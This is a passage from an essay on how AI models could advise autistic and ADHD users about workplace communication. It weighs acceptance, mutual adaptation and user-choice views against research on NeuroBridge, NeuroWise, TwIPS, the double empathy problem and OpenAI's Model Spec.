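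This objection differs from ASAN's. A human therapist who rewards a child for making eye contact violates ASAN's principles but not A4A's central one, whereas a chatbot that encouraged the child to stim freely would violate only A4A's. In the statement, the board touches on conformity only in passing, when it mentions a toy that "teaches" a girl how to smile. Making assistants more accepting of autistic behaviour would therefore not satisfy A4A, and might worsen the problem it describes, since a more accepting chatbot is a more attractive substitute for company.

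The statement cites no research for its broader claims, such as that these therapy programs exist solely to save money. It also doesn't cover using an assistant to word an email to a manager, which replaces human contact only if the employee would otherwise have asked a friend. A4A's advice is probably good for someone who has a friend to ask, but many people use an assistant because they have nobody to ask, or because asking a person means masking in front of them.

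### People who want to learn the norms

The movement's critics include autistic people. *Toward understanding and enhancing self-determination*, an interview study of autistic adults without intellectual disability, found that participants wanted a society in which they could unmask. It contrasts them with autistic men in earlier research who saw learning to act in neurotypical ways as positive and felt that it gave them more autonomy, especially those diagnosed late. The participants in the newer study who felt most in control of their lives had also often been diagnosed late, but they attributed that control to having escaped the prejudice attached to the label.

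These accounts are compatible, because someone can gain freedom by learning the rules and also resent needing them to be free. But the accounts make it hard to claim that autistic people as a group reject such coaching. An assistant that assumed they did would overrule some of its users in the name of their authenticity.

Not coaching people to mask also risks leaving them unprepared. *Teaching higher education staff to understand and support autistic students* describes masking as often anxious and exhausting, but accepts that it can help a person fit in and protect them from bullying. Encouraging masking does nothing to change an unwelcoming environment, as the paper points out, but students who are being bullied need help before that environment improves.

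ASAN proposes giving people the information and letting them decide. This answers most of the objection, since the employee would still learn how the manager is likely to see a public correction. It works less well when the user wants a recommendation. "Your manager may mark you down for this" is worded neutrally, but an anxious employee will hear an instruction. An employee with ADHD who asks what to do and gets five options with their consequences may do none of them. An assistant can explain the options neutrally and still, when asked, say which one it would pick and why.

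### Who speaks for autistic people

Critics also question the movement's right to speak for all autistic people. Parents of children with severe impairments have told researchers that self-advocacy organisations alienate them. Akbulut and Bird cite a proposal to subsidise tracking devices for autistic children who wander off. Parents argued that the devices could keep their children safe, but leading self-advocacy groups opposed the plan. Critics conclude that these groups put the independence of autistic adults ahead of the needs of people who cannot speak for themselves.

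In *letter to jim sinclair* (2012), a post on a personal blog, a parent writes that there would be no need to worry or grieve if the son were sure to turn out like Sinclair, "intelligent, articulate, self confident and alive." Sinclair had in fact written about children who may never speak and may need lifelong care, and insisted that parents could reach them too. ASAN likewise applies its principles to non-speaking people and those with intellectual disabilities, and complains that services often offer them only ABA. But an organization can include people in its principles without knowing what they want, and parents do not always know either.

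To bring data to the dispute, Akbulut and Bird collected about 1.66 million tweets from four groups: 134 self-advocacy organisations, 137 other autism organisations, 10,687 autistic people and 10,827 parents of autistic children. They first trained a language model on another 5.1 million tweets by other users, then trained a separate copy of it on each group's tweets. Such a model represents a word by the contexts it appears in, so if two groups use "autism" in similar contexts, their models will represent it similarly.

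They report that self-advocacy organisations use words more as autistic people do, and that the other organisations use them more as parents do. The pattern held in all 48,000 runs with different settings and samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the difference is tiny, about 0.015 of a standard deviation. The two findings are also the same result, identical to the last decimal place, because the second calculation is the first with both pairs of labels swapped. This result shows that self-advocacy organisations lean toward autistic people's language more than the other organisations do, but not which way either kind leans on its own.

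*Who Tweets for the autistic community?* (2025), a summary by CRAE, an autism research centre at University College London, adds two "big ifs": that Twitter represents the community, and that the automatic sorting of users did not introduce errors. The first matters more here, because every autistic person in the data could write tweets and chose to describe themselves as autistic in a public profile. The study therefore supports the claim that self-advocacy groups sound like autistic people who speak for themselves online, but it doesn't show whether they represent other autistic people.

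This criticism applies less to an assistant that helps with emails and meetings than to therapy, because the people who ask for that help are mostly verbal adults, much like the people who run self-advocacy groups. The criticism would matter far more if developers treated the movement's principles as settled guidance for tools aimed at non-speaking children.

### An answer to "show some humility"

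An assistant that followed this view would first say that the figure was wrong and that correcting it helped the team. It would then explain that the manager probably disliked that the correction was public, and present this as information about the manager and the office, without implying that the employee had behaved badly. It would not suggest apologizing or tell the employee to speak less in meetings.

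If the employee wanted to reply, the assistant might suggest asking directly: "Was the problem that I corrected the figure, or that I did it in front of the team?" It should warn that some managers would welcome the question, while others would see it as a repeat of the behavior they objected to. It would also suggest a workplace change, such as a shared thread where anyone can post corrections during a meeting. That would help an employee with ADHD who cannot hold the thought until afterwards, and probably some neurotypical colleagues who noticed the wrong figure but kept quiet.

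If the employee still prefers the softened note, on ASAN's version of the view the assistant should write it, keep the correct figure, and leave out any apology the employee did not ask for.

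## The case for asking both sides to adapt

No matter how well the employee words a reply, the manager may keep sending messages like "show some humility" without explaining what to do differently. People who want both sides to adapt think an assistant should treat the manager's unclear messages as half of the problem.

This case starts from Milton's double empathy problem, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which non-autistic people misread autistic people. If the misunderstanding is mutual, an assistant that corrects only the autistic person makes that person do all the adapting. Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to employment in *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support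 for Autistic and IDD Workers*. They interviewed 11 relatives and support professionals of workers with autism or intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD), and concluded that a tool that only helps workers adapt how they communicate leaves the unclear communication unchanged.

When two people misunderstand each other, they shouldn't necessarily do equal work to fix it, since one of them may be able to do so with far less effort. In the meeting case, that person could well be the manager, who only needed to add one sentence saying what to do next time.

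On this view, an assistant should explain other people to the user and also help other people understand the user. It should also coach neurotypical people who have autistic colleagues, friends or relatives. Park and colleagues add that making non-autistic people do all the adapting would be just as wrong as making autistic people do it all.

Milton's thesis is about autism and fits ADHD less well. A manager may understand exactly why an employee with ADHD interrupted and still dislike it. The manager's part in adapting is mostly to change how meetings run. The National Autistic Society's *A guide to supporting neurodivergent colleagues* suggests setting regular time for discussion so that nobody has to listen in silence for too long.

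### NeuroBridge: practice with a literal partner

*NeuroBridge* presents a practice chat for neurotypical people. The user enters a name, pronouns and a topic, and a language model sets up a conversation with a character who writes directly and takes words literally. In the paper's example, Mark wants to discuss machine learning with Julia, a new friend who knows the subject.

Mark types a question about speeding up a vision model on a small device. Before sending it, the system shows him three rewordings and has him pick the best one for an autistic reader. In one, he asks which methods he could use. The other two begin "Is there a way" and "Do you know how", so a literal reader could answer either with just "yes".

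If Mark picks "Is there a way", Julia asks whether he wants to know if it is possible or wants specific methods. A feedback panel then explains both readings, shows him the clearer wording and why it is clearer, and gives him a follow-up message to send. If he picks the clear version, Julia answers the question and the panel explains how the other two options could have gone wrong.

The system covers four kinds of misunderstanding:

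| Situation | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect request | "Can you open the window?" | A question about ability, or a request |
| Figure of speech | "She has a chip on her shoulder." | Something on her shoulder, or a grudge |
| Ambiguous emoji | A fire emoji after a presentation | Praise, or sarcasm |
| Apparent bluntness | "I don't like your idea at all." | A plain opinion, or harsh criticism |

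In the bluntness exercise, the character sends the awkward message and the user chooses from three replies, two of which treat the message as rude. If the user sends one of those two, the character explains that it meant no offence. A manager who did this exercise would be practising for something close to the meeting case.

Twelve neurotypical people aged 18 to 34, recruited on a university campus, worked through each situation twice. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average rating of 5.83 to the statement that the simulation helped them recognise differences in communication style, and 5.58 to the statement that it would influence how they communicate with autistic people. The only change in behaviour observed in the study was inside the simulation, where most participants picked the clear wording when a similar situation came up again and cited the earlier feedback as their reason.

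After the simulation, all twelve participants described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others". The researchers had not asked them this beforehand, so the participants may already have held this view. They also tended to agree that social skills training can benefit autistic people, with an average rating of 5.33. *NeuroBridge* links this to stereotypes that the simulation reinforced in some participants. But a person can consistently believe that autistic people may benefit from training and that others should learn too, which is roughly what asking both sides to adapt means.

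The bluntness exercise was the least successful. Several participants saw nothing blunt in the character's messages and couldn't understand why the system offered replies such as "What's with the attitude?" All the defensive reactions in the study came from this exercise. One participant said the feedback focused too much on the character and took agency from the user. Another, who has an autistic sister, wanted the feedback to acknowledge that frustration is normal before suggesting improvements.

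### NeuroWise: practice with a visible stress level

*NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a harder conversation. Alex, an autistic character played by the language model GPT-4o-mini, has pizza every Friday night. The user comes home with strong-smelling Thai food instead and has to deal with Alex's distress.

The model sorts each of the user's messages into a category, such as validation, pressure or offering options. Fixed rules then move a stress bar between 0 and 100%. When the stress rises significantly, two more features appear. The Interpreter explains what Alex may be experiencing and why, and the Coach suggests how to respond, for example by acknowledging the upset or offering a choice.

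Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 30 neurotypical adults to use either NeuroWise or a version of the chat with Alex that lacked the three features. Before and after the chat, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules, and that a person with good intentions doesn't really need to change how they communicate. Agreement fell by 0.63 points in the NeuroWise group and rose by 0.30 in the plain-chat group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

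Tang and colleagues conclude that a difficult conversation without any interpretation pushes people toward blaming the autistic person. If so, contact alone may do harm, and employers who hope that colleagues will get used to each other have reason to worry. But the test compares the two groups' changes with each other, so it doesn't establish that the plain-chat group, which had only fifteen people, got worse.

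NeuroWise users also finished in a median of 8 turns, compared with 11 for the plain chat, and Alex's final stress level was similar in both groups. The paper describes this as 37% fewer turns, although a drop from 11 to 8 is 27%. It is also doubtful that a shorter conversation is better when somebody is upset.

Users rated the Interpreter 6.27 out of 7 for helpfulness and the Coach 5.93. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding matters more than being told what to say. The difference is too small to settle the question, but the idea is worth testing because any general-purpose assistant could add an explanation of the other person to its advice.

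Neither study tested whether anyone got on better with an autistic person. AiCoVE, a project still in development, may come closer to testing this. Vanderbilt University's *Dr. Nigel Newbutt on AiCoVE, Empathy, and the Future of Neurodiverse Collaboration* describes two people doing a task together from separate places, neither knowing whether the other is autistic, while an AI system coaches both. The system uses eye tracking and heart rate to detect stress. Curry and colleagues warn that such signals show arousal but not its cause, and that an employer could use a support tool for surveillance.

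### Two-way help in an ordinary chat

The assistant can talk only to the employee, but it can still avoid treating the manager's message as clear and the employee as the one who failed to understand it. Read literally, "show some humility next time" describes an attitude rather than an action. It might mean "correct me in private", "put it as a question" or "don't correct me at all". The assistant can list these readings and say that the message doesn't make clear which one the manager meant.

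It can then help the employee explain themselves, perhaps in a short note that states a preference without apologising for it: "I find direct feedback easiest to act on. If I do something in a meeting that you'd like me to change, please tell me exactly what."

Curry and colleagues say that supervisors should, in return, state the standard that applies, the change they want, and whether the message is coaching or a formal concern. The manager in this case could have written: "You were right about the figure. Next time, please message me instead of saying it in front of the team. This is only advice." An employee reading that doesn't have to guess whether their job is at risk. The National Autistic Society also recommends giving feedback in writing and in precise language, though the manager's actual message shows that writing alone isn't enough.

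Park and colleagues imagine software that, when a misunderstanding arises, would offer the sender a chance to rephrase and the receiver help with a clarifying question. In an ordinary chat, the assistant can help only the receiver.

### A manager who has not asked for coaching

The people who tried NeuroBridge and NeuroWise were volunteers, and nobody's authority was at stake. Even so, some became defensive about bluntness. A manager who has just been embarrassed in front of a team will probably be less open to a lesson, especially one from the employee responsible. *NeuroBridge* raises the question of how people in authority would take such feedback, but doesn't test it.

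Employers could train managers before any conflict starts. In *How Long Does it Last?* (May, Whelpley and colleagues, 2025), trained raters were as willing to hire autistic candidates as others. The training took about half an hour and featured autistic adults describing their own experience. Participants had to pass a quiz at the end of each of its two videos. The study had no untrained group, so the evidence that training helped comes from comparing it with Whelpley and May's earlier experiment, in which raters watched the same candidate videos without training or knowledge of the diagnoses. The study also measured hiring decisions about strangers, which may be easier to change than a manager's irritation with a subordinate.

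The assistant has a more ordinary opportunity when the manager asks it for advice on dealing with an employee who embarrassed them. It can then suggest that the correction may have been an attempt to help, and offer a clearer version of the message, without guessing at a diagnosis. Acas, the British workplace advisory service, tells employers who suspect that someone is neurodivergent not to ask about it directly, but to talk about what they have noticed and what support might help.

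### The risk of explaining oneself

Asking others to adapt usually means disclosing something about oneself, and the person with less power takes most of the risk. The *2026 Neurodiversity at Work Survey* reports that the share of neurodivergent employees who worry about disclosure has grown by 11 percentage points since 2024. May and colleagues cite a study of 238 autistic adults in which only a third of those who had disclosed to their supervisors rated the effect as positive. In another study they cite, of 254 autistic adults, those who had disclosed to their employers were more than three times as likely to have a job. The second study is weaker evidence for disclosure than it seems, because people may disclose mainly where they already feel safe, and someone without an employer has nobody to tell.

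McDowall and Srinivasan (2026), in *Neurodiversity in Business*, report that employers name lack of disclosure among the biggest barriers to making adjustments. An employer that adapts only after someone discloses is asking the employee to take the first step.

A note about preferring direct feedback avoids much of this risk because it names no diagnosis. Acas says that nobody has to tell an employer they are neurodivergent, and that employees should be able to get support without doing so. The note may still make a manager wonder whether the employee is neurodivergent, and a hostile manager could read it as a complaint. An assistant should therefore not mention autism or ADHD in the note unless the user asks it to, even if the user mentioned a diagnosis earlier in the chat.

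### Who decides how the autistic character behaves

Several people who tried NeuroBridge said it was the closest they had come to talking with an autistic person. If its autistic character is a stereotype, they may have no way to notice. One participant thought the character's reading comprehension was "a bit below average".

As a precaution, the designers had three autistic students test the system at three stages of development and review its feedback. The students asked for the character to respond to unclear messages with "Do you mean X or Y?" because that was how they handled uncertainty themselves. The prompts also never mention autism. Instead, they give the model written examples of direct and literal replies, which keeps it from drawing on its associations with the word. Still, three students from one university can't represent autistic people in general, and the participants who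 worried about stereotypes had only one kind of character to learn from.

This criticism applies more strongly to NeuroWise. Alex runs on GPT-4o-mini, which Park and colleagues found tends to portray autistic people as socially dependent. Tang and colleagues found good agreement between the stress scores and two human raters, but they don't report that either rater was autistic, and they leave involving autistic collaborators in design and evaluation to future work. So when the Interpreter explains what Alex feels, users learn a language model's account of autistic distress that no autistic person is reported to have checked. AiCoVE employs autistic people as consultants, testers and designers, and its participants work with a real partner rather than a simulated one.

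### An offer to the manager

An assistant following this view would explain why the manager was probably annoyed, and would also tell the employee that the manager's reply was too vague to act on. It would then suggest a message in which the employee offers to change something and asks the manager to do the same: "If I spot a wrong figure again, I'll message you first. I wasn't sure what you meant by humility, so please tell me directly if there's something else you'd like me to do."

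An employee with ADHD may be unable to keep a promise to wait to speak. The assistant could suggest asking the manager to pause for corrections after presenting figures, which would give the employee a moment to speak and take the manager a few seconds.

Before the employee sends anything, the assistant should ask how the manager usually responds to requests like this. A reasonable manager may welcome a clear arrangement. If the manager punishes any sign of criticism, the employee might do better to send only the first sentence, although that would mean only the employee adapts.

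## The case for letting the user choose the norms

Some employees would gladly do all the adapting if it got them through the next review, and others would rather look for another job. A fourth group thinks that employees, as adults, are entitled to decide when fitting in is worth the effort. In their view, the assistant should find out what the user wants, explain the options and their likely drawbacks, and help with whichever one the user picks.

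The main argument is that the user lives with the consequences, and the assistant lacks most of the information needed to judge them, such as how badly the user needs their job or how much energy they have left after a day of meetings. Autistic people also want different things. In Carnegie Mellon University's article on workplace advice, Begel contrasts the wish to be oneself with the wish to get along and be liked. An assistant that always teaches the prevailing norms, or always discourages masking, therefore fails some of the people it advises.

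ASAN would also let the employee send a softened note, so the two views often lead to the same answer. But ASAN thinks a service should not aim to make anyone look less autistic, whereas on the user-choice view someone can ask for help passing as neurotypical at a wedding without having to explain why.

### Turning masking up and down

This view assumes that people can vary their masking on purpose, and some clearly do. In *TwIPS*, Haroon and Dogar (2024) tested a texting app with eight autistic people at an American university, four of whom had a formal diagnosis. One woman compared masking to a "transparency slider" that she moved to show more or less of her personality, depending on who she was with. Another masked with strangers until they knew each other well enough to stop. A third completely rewrote any message that needed masking, which isn't possible in spoken conversation.

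The woman with the slider also warned against copying other people, because others will then keep treating you as the person you copied. She wanted her masking to be "more like a translator than a cover", so that she still sounded like herself but others could understand her. Her distinction is close to the one between rewording a message and hiding a trait. But she felt that social norms required her to mask much of the time, so she may not have been free to move the slider all the way.

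The app, which runs on GPT-4, has three features. Interpret explains the tone and meaning of an incoming message, including sarcasm, figures of speech and emoji. Preview predicts how the recipient will feel about a draft. If Preview classifies the draft as blunt, the app holds it back and the third feature, Suggest, offers a softer version meant to keep the meaning. The user can still send the original by pressing the button again.

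Participants texted a fictional friend called Ben. They first planned a birthday surprise using scripted lines, some deliberately blunt, which they could send, edit or replace. Then they planned a trip in their own words while GPT-4 played Ben. They rated whether they would like to keep each feature in their everyday chat app, giving Interpret an average of 6.25 out of 7, Preview 5.88 and Suggest 5.13.

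Some of Suggest's rewrites help explain its lower score. It changed a scripted question about whether it was really necessary to invite other people to the party into an open question about whether to keep the party small or invite everyone. The woman with the slider noticed that her preference for a small party had disappeared, and thought accepting every suggestion would make her passive and probably less happy. Preview had a different problem. It warned another participant that she might sound dismissive of the idea when she told Ben that organising large groups was a hassle, and she replied that this was exactly her point.

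Preview fits the user-choice view better than Suggest, because a user can accept the prediction and still send the message. But Ben was not a real person, so the study doesn't show whether Preview predicts people's reactions accurately. The app also corrects in only one direction, since it has no feature for making a vague message more direct. Haroon and Dogar later worked on *NeuroBridge*, which coaches neurotypical people instead.

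### Why users and a job coach disagreed

*It's the only thing I can trust* offers early evidence on how much people want an adviser to ask about their goals. Eleven autistic adults brought their own workplace questions to what they thought were two chatbots. One was GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student typing replies. Participants chatted twice with each, for up to ten minutes at a time.

Nine of the eleven preferred GPT-4. On average, they rated its helpfulness 5.75 out of 7 and the student's 4.2. GPT-4 kept its advantage among the last five participants, even though the researchers delayed its replies to them and kept those replies close to the student's in length.

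The student often asked follow-up questions, including what the user wanted to do and why, which is roughly what the user-choice view recommends. The questions put off seven participants. GPT-4 usually guessed the missing context and answered at once, which worried four participants. Two participants had both complaints, so neither always asking nor always guessing would have suited them.

The researchers then showed the chats to a counsellor who coaches neurodivergent people for work. She thought some of GPT-4's advice was excellent, such as keeping a written record of attempts to resolve a conflict with a supervisor. Other advice assumed a neurotypical reader. For example, GPT-4 told one user to be approachable, but an autistic person may not know what that involves, and it is usually taken to include eye contact.

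She also objected to advice to embrace one's unique qualities, because many autistic people have found that being themselves at work causes problems. She thought GPT-4 was too optimistic because it helped a user plan how to ask a supervisor for an accommodation, but not what to do if the supervisor refused.

The participants and the coach can both be right, because they judged different things. Participants rated a conversation they had just had, and praised its clear layout, speed and privacy more than the substance of the advice. Many also had little to compare it with. Five said they had no one to rely on for help with communication at work, and one described her husband's advice as hurtful. The coach compared GPT-4 with her own practice and considered what would happen when somebody followed the advice. Even very clear advice can get someone into trouble, and the study did not follow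 participants back to work to see whether this happened.

*It's the only thing I can trust* treats the disagreement as a conflict between what disabled people want and what society considers good. That seems overstated, because anyone who wants an accommodation needs a plan in case it is refused, whatever they think about social norms. The conflict over norms is clearer where GPT-4 advised people to smile, maintain eye contact or join large group discussions. It gave such advice even to participants who had said they were autistic, though less often. On the user-choice view, this was a mistake because the participants may not have wanted to do these things.

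The study is small, and the GPT-4 of 2023 is long out of date. Nine of the participants were women and nine had degrees. The researchers consulted only one coach, and she seems to have advised the student before the experiment, so her finding that the student's answers were satisfactory is not independent.

### When other people choose for the worker

Adults with intellectual disabilities also have a claim to decide how much they try to fit in, but other people often speak for them. Curry and colleagues, for example, interviewed relatives and support professionals but none of the workers themselves, so their findings show what supporters think would help. Each supporter described a confusing episode at work and then used a chatbot to design a tool for it.

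One person proposed a quiet audio reminder for a shop worker whose chat with a customer had gone on too long. Another designed a brooch to signal when the wearer stood too close to someone. Others wanted a private way to ask human resources questions, or a tool to explain a supervisor's feedback. The reminder and the brooch would steer the worker toward expected behaviour, a goal chosen by someone else. The private question tool would leave more of the decision to the worker.

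Curry and colleagues conclude that workers should control when a tool is active, what it records and who sees the results. Supporters may help set it up if the worker invites them, but should not override the worker's choices. The researchers also warn that supporters' accounts often differ from what people with intellectual disabilities report about themselves, and that agreement is weakest on relationships and self-determination. Those subjects matter most here, so the interviews provide little evidence of which norms the workers themselves would choose.

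### OpenAI's policy on autonomy

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, comes close to the user-choice view. Its aim is to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI makes as many rules as possible into guidelines, which users can override without saying so. The model may infer from the context or the user's history that a guideline doesn't apply.

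An assistant can respect a user's autonomy and still disagree with them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that its models should help users make their own best decisions, which includes working to understand their goals and giving critical feedback where appropriate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. An employee who writes that their manager is out to get them may be relying on such a premise.

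OpenAI's policy limits the user's choice of social norms by ranking developers' instructions above users'. If an employer builds a staff chatbot on an OpenAI model and tells it to encourage deference to managers, that instruction would normally prevail over an employee's wish to stay blunt. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors, but employees rarely choose their employer's software.

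The other limit concerns wellbeing. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world. It discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and users cannot override it. The section doesn't forbid help with messages, but it makes it relevant whether someone has stopped talking to colleagues without the assistant's help.

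None of the policy changes OpenAI describes in its notes from September 2025 to August 2026 concerns autism or ADHD. ChatGPT's settings let users adjust its tone, warmth and use of emoji when it talks to them, but users can't use these settings to specify how blunt they want to be with a manager. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the policy, so the policy is better evidence of what the company intends than of the advice an employee will get.

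### When the user states no preference

Many people who paste in a draft and ask for help don't say which norms they want to follow, so the assistant has to choose a tone. OpenAI defends defaults by arguing that working out every answer from general principles would be impractical and would make models less predictable. One of its examples is whether to explain code or just supply it. A programmer can see at once whether the explanation is there, but an employee who gets back a politer message may not realise that the assistant chose a standard for them.

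The user-choice view still needs a default, and that default will favour one of the other three views. The best option seems to be keeping the user's own tone unless it would defeat the purpose of the message. If that tone might cause trouble, the assistant can add a one-sentence warning, such as "Your manager may read this as a refusal. Do you want it softer?" This default will sometimes leave in bluntness the user would rather remove, but the user can see the warning and ask for a change. It is harder for users to notice when the assistant has silently removed something they wanted to keep.

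If an assistant asked more questions, it would have less need for a default, but answering them is tiring. One autistic user quoted by Ma and colleagues valued ChatGPT because "it lets you outsource your executive functions", meaning the mental work of planning and getting started. Users given a long list of options have to do that work themselves.

Settings can be a burden too. TwIPS checked drafts automatically in the first conversation and added a button to check them on request in the second. One participant thought the button would make autistic people overthink, while another compared the automatic checks to the sword of Damocles. Haroon and Dogar conclude that users need control, but that too many controls would overwhelm them. Participants in the study of stereotypes in AI advice also asked for controls. A saved preference could spare people repeated questions, though someone who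 is blunt with friends and careful with clients would need more than one.

### Choosing under pressure and without the facts

Pearson and Rose's argument about stigma is a problem for this view, because a preference for masking may come from years of punishment for not masking. Defenders can reply that the employee still has to deal with this manager, and that an assistant has no better way of knowing what the employee would want in a kinder workplace. This is a good reason not to overrule the employee. But deferring to the employee leaves the stigma in place, because the manager never learns to accept a plain correction, even though each person who softens a message may be choosing sensibly.

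People also choose badly when they don't know what is at stake. A job coach told Curry and colleagues that feedback could sound like "a nice-to-have" when someone's job depended on it. Another worker asked about using bereavement leave to visit a dying relative. The relative was still alive when the worker next came in, and management decided the request had been dishonest and fired him. He could not have weighed that risk without knowing how management would interpret his request.

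An assistant that respects the user's choice must therefore volunteer some information about how other people are likely to react. In doing so it partly teaches the prevailing norms, but it doesn't assume the user will want to follow them.

### Three options for the employee

In the meeting case, the assistant would explain the manager's objection much as it would under the other views, and add that the message could be anything from passing irritation to an early warning. It would then ask one question, "What matters most to you here?" It would include a few options in the same reply, because many people dislike answering questions before they get any help.

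| What the employee wants | What they might do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| To calm things down | Write "I'll bring corrections to you privately next time." | Wrong figures may stand during meetings, and someone with ADHD may break the promise |
| To keep correcting errors openly | Write "I'd like to keep flagging wrong figures in meetings. How should I do it?" | The manager may take this as defiance |
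| To spend no more effort on it | Send nothing | The employee still won't know what the manager meant |

The assistant would help with any of these, including the second, even if it expected the manager to react badly. It would state that risk once and then write the best version it could.

If the employee replied "just tell me what to send", the assistant should treat that as a choice too and recommend a message. With a review coming up, it would probably suggest the first. If the employee had already said they were tired of staying quiet about mistakes, it would suggest the second.

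## Is social friction a deficit in one person or a mismatch between two?

Which reply suits the employee depends partly on what went wrong in the meeting. If the employee missed a sign of embarrassment that most people would have noticed, practice at noticing such signs might help. But if the manager also misread the employee, and took a helpful correction for a put-down, training only the employee would leave the manager's misreading unaddressed. The deficit view therefore favours coaching the user, while the mismatch view favours adaptation by both people.

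### From mind-blindness to double empathy

In the 1980s, Simon Baron-Cohen and other psychologists proposed that autistic people lack a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. Their best-known evidence came from the Sally–Anne test. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "the box" has missed that Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. Baron-Cohen later called the supposed deficit "mind-blindness".

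The evidence for this account has since weakened. Several teams failed to replicate the results of such tests, and many autistic people pass them. In large studies, some by Baron-Cohen, autistic people averaged lower scores on tests of empathy and theory of mind, but roughly 40 to 60% showed no impairment.

Many of these tests also ask autistic people to interpret non-autistic people. A low score might reflect a general inability to infer what others think and feel, or only trouble doing so with people whose minds work differently from one's own.

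Milton's 2012 paper offers a theory of social friction as a mismatch between two people. He argued from sociology that mutual understanding is a property of an exchange between people, so it makes little sense to locate its failure inside one of them. Everyone has assumptions about social life, including what counts as rude, and most people usually meet others who share theirs. In his account, the further apart two people's assumptions are, the worse the breakdown in understanding. *The social self*, a paper on communication in pairs, quotes his definition of the double empathy problem as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors".

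Autistic and non-autistic people experience the breakdown in understanding between them differently. *Autism and the ‘double empathy problem’* (Milton, Waldock and Keates, 2023), a chapter quoted in Stimpunks' *Double empathy problem*, describes it as new to many non-autistic people but commonplace for autistic people. A non-autistic person who rarely encounters it can easily assume something is wrong with the other person. Autistic people encounter it every day and have to learn how the majority thinks to get by.

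People who argue about the theory often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Non-autistic people misread autistic people.
- Autistic people do better with each other than with non-autistic people.
- Autistic people have no social difficulties of their own.

Milton's theory depends on autistic and non-autistic people misreading each other, and it suggests that autistic people should find each other easier to understand. The theory could still be true if autistic people also had other social difficulties.

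### How well non-autistic people read autistic people

Studies usually test how well autistic people read others, but several experiments have tested how well others read them. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* (Rum, Genzer et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Edey and colleagues that used animations based on the movements of autistic and non-autistic people. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying the mental states behind the autistic people's animations. In Cheang et al. (2024), viewers watched videos of people recounting emotional events and, without knowing the diagnoses, tracked the autistic narrators' feelings less accurately.

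*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which non-autistic people overestimated how egocentric autistic people are. The manager who asked for "humility" may have made this mistake. *Double Empathy On Stage* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) reports a related finding that Milton described in a 2026 keynote. When autistic people and their non-autistic relatives misunderstood each other, the relatives blamed the autistic person, while the autistic people considered both sides.

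Autistic people's expressions may still be harder for anyone to read, including other autistic people. Only experiments with both autistic and non-autistic observers can rule this out. Crompton and colleagues cite some on body movement, in which autistic observers predicted autistic people's actions better than they predicted non-autistic people's, and non-autistic observers did the reverse. We would expect this pattern from a mismatch, though predicting a movement is much simpler than understanding why somebody is upset.

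People can also dislike someone without misreading them. Rum and colleagues report that, in a 2017 study by Noah Sasson and colleagues, non-autistic observers judged autistic adults less favourably than non-autistic adults on first impression and were less interested in interacting with them. According to Umwelt's *The double empathy problem*, an anonymous explainer, these impressions formed within seconds of watching a video, and the bias disappeared when raters read the same conversations as text. Umwelt is a weak source, but the result resembles Whelpley and May's hiring experiment, in which only the raters who watched the candidates rated the autistic ones lower.

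So the raters were reacting to autistic people's faces, voices and movements more than to their words. This is good evidence that the observer contributes to social friction, but weaker evidence of failed empathy, because a rater who dislikes a flat voice may still have understood the speaker. The transcript result matters less in the meeting case, because correcting a manager in public can annoy people whatever the tone of voice.

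### Passing a story along a chain

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) adapted the children's game of telephone to test whether autistic people communicate better with each other. If autistic people have a communication deficit, a chain of only autistic people should do worst, because every teller and listener has the deficit. If the problem is a mismatch, a chain that mixes autistic and non-autistic people should do worst.

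Seventy-two adults formed nine chains of eight people. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure. That person retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in.

| Chain | Average details passed on, out of 30 | Average as a share of what the first person passed on |
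|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 12.4 | 59% |
| Autistic | 13.0 | 64% |
| Mixed | 8.9 | 52% |

The mixed chains did significantly worse on both measures, and the other two kinds did not differ significantly from each other. A mismatch would produce this pattern, and supporters of Milton's theory often cite the result.

But much of the gap was there from the start. In the study's regression, the first person in a mixed chain passed on about five and a half fewer details than the first person in a non-autistic chain. Crompton and colleagues report that the mixed chains then lost details faster, but by their own coefficient those chains lost details more slowly, and the gap shrank to about one and a half details by the eighth person.

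The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic, so much of the result depends on how three non-autistic people retold a story to an autistic listener. They may have simplified it for the listener or felt anxious, as the researchers suggest, but they may also just have had poor memories. With only three chains of each kind, a few forgetful people can make a large difference.

The 2025 study by Crompton and colleagues was a much better test. It involved 311 adults at universities in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of about six. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, which left them little room to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. About a third of the participants did not know who in their chain was autistic.

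This time the mixed chains did no worse. A model that ignored the type of chain was better supported than one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. The autistic chains again did about as well as the non-autistic ones overall. They lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster, but the researchers had not predicted this and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

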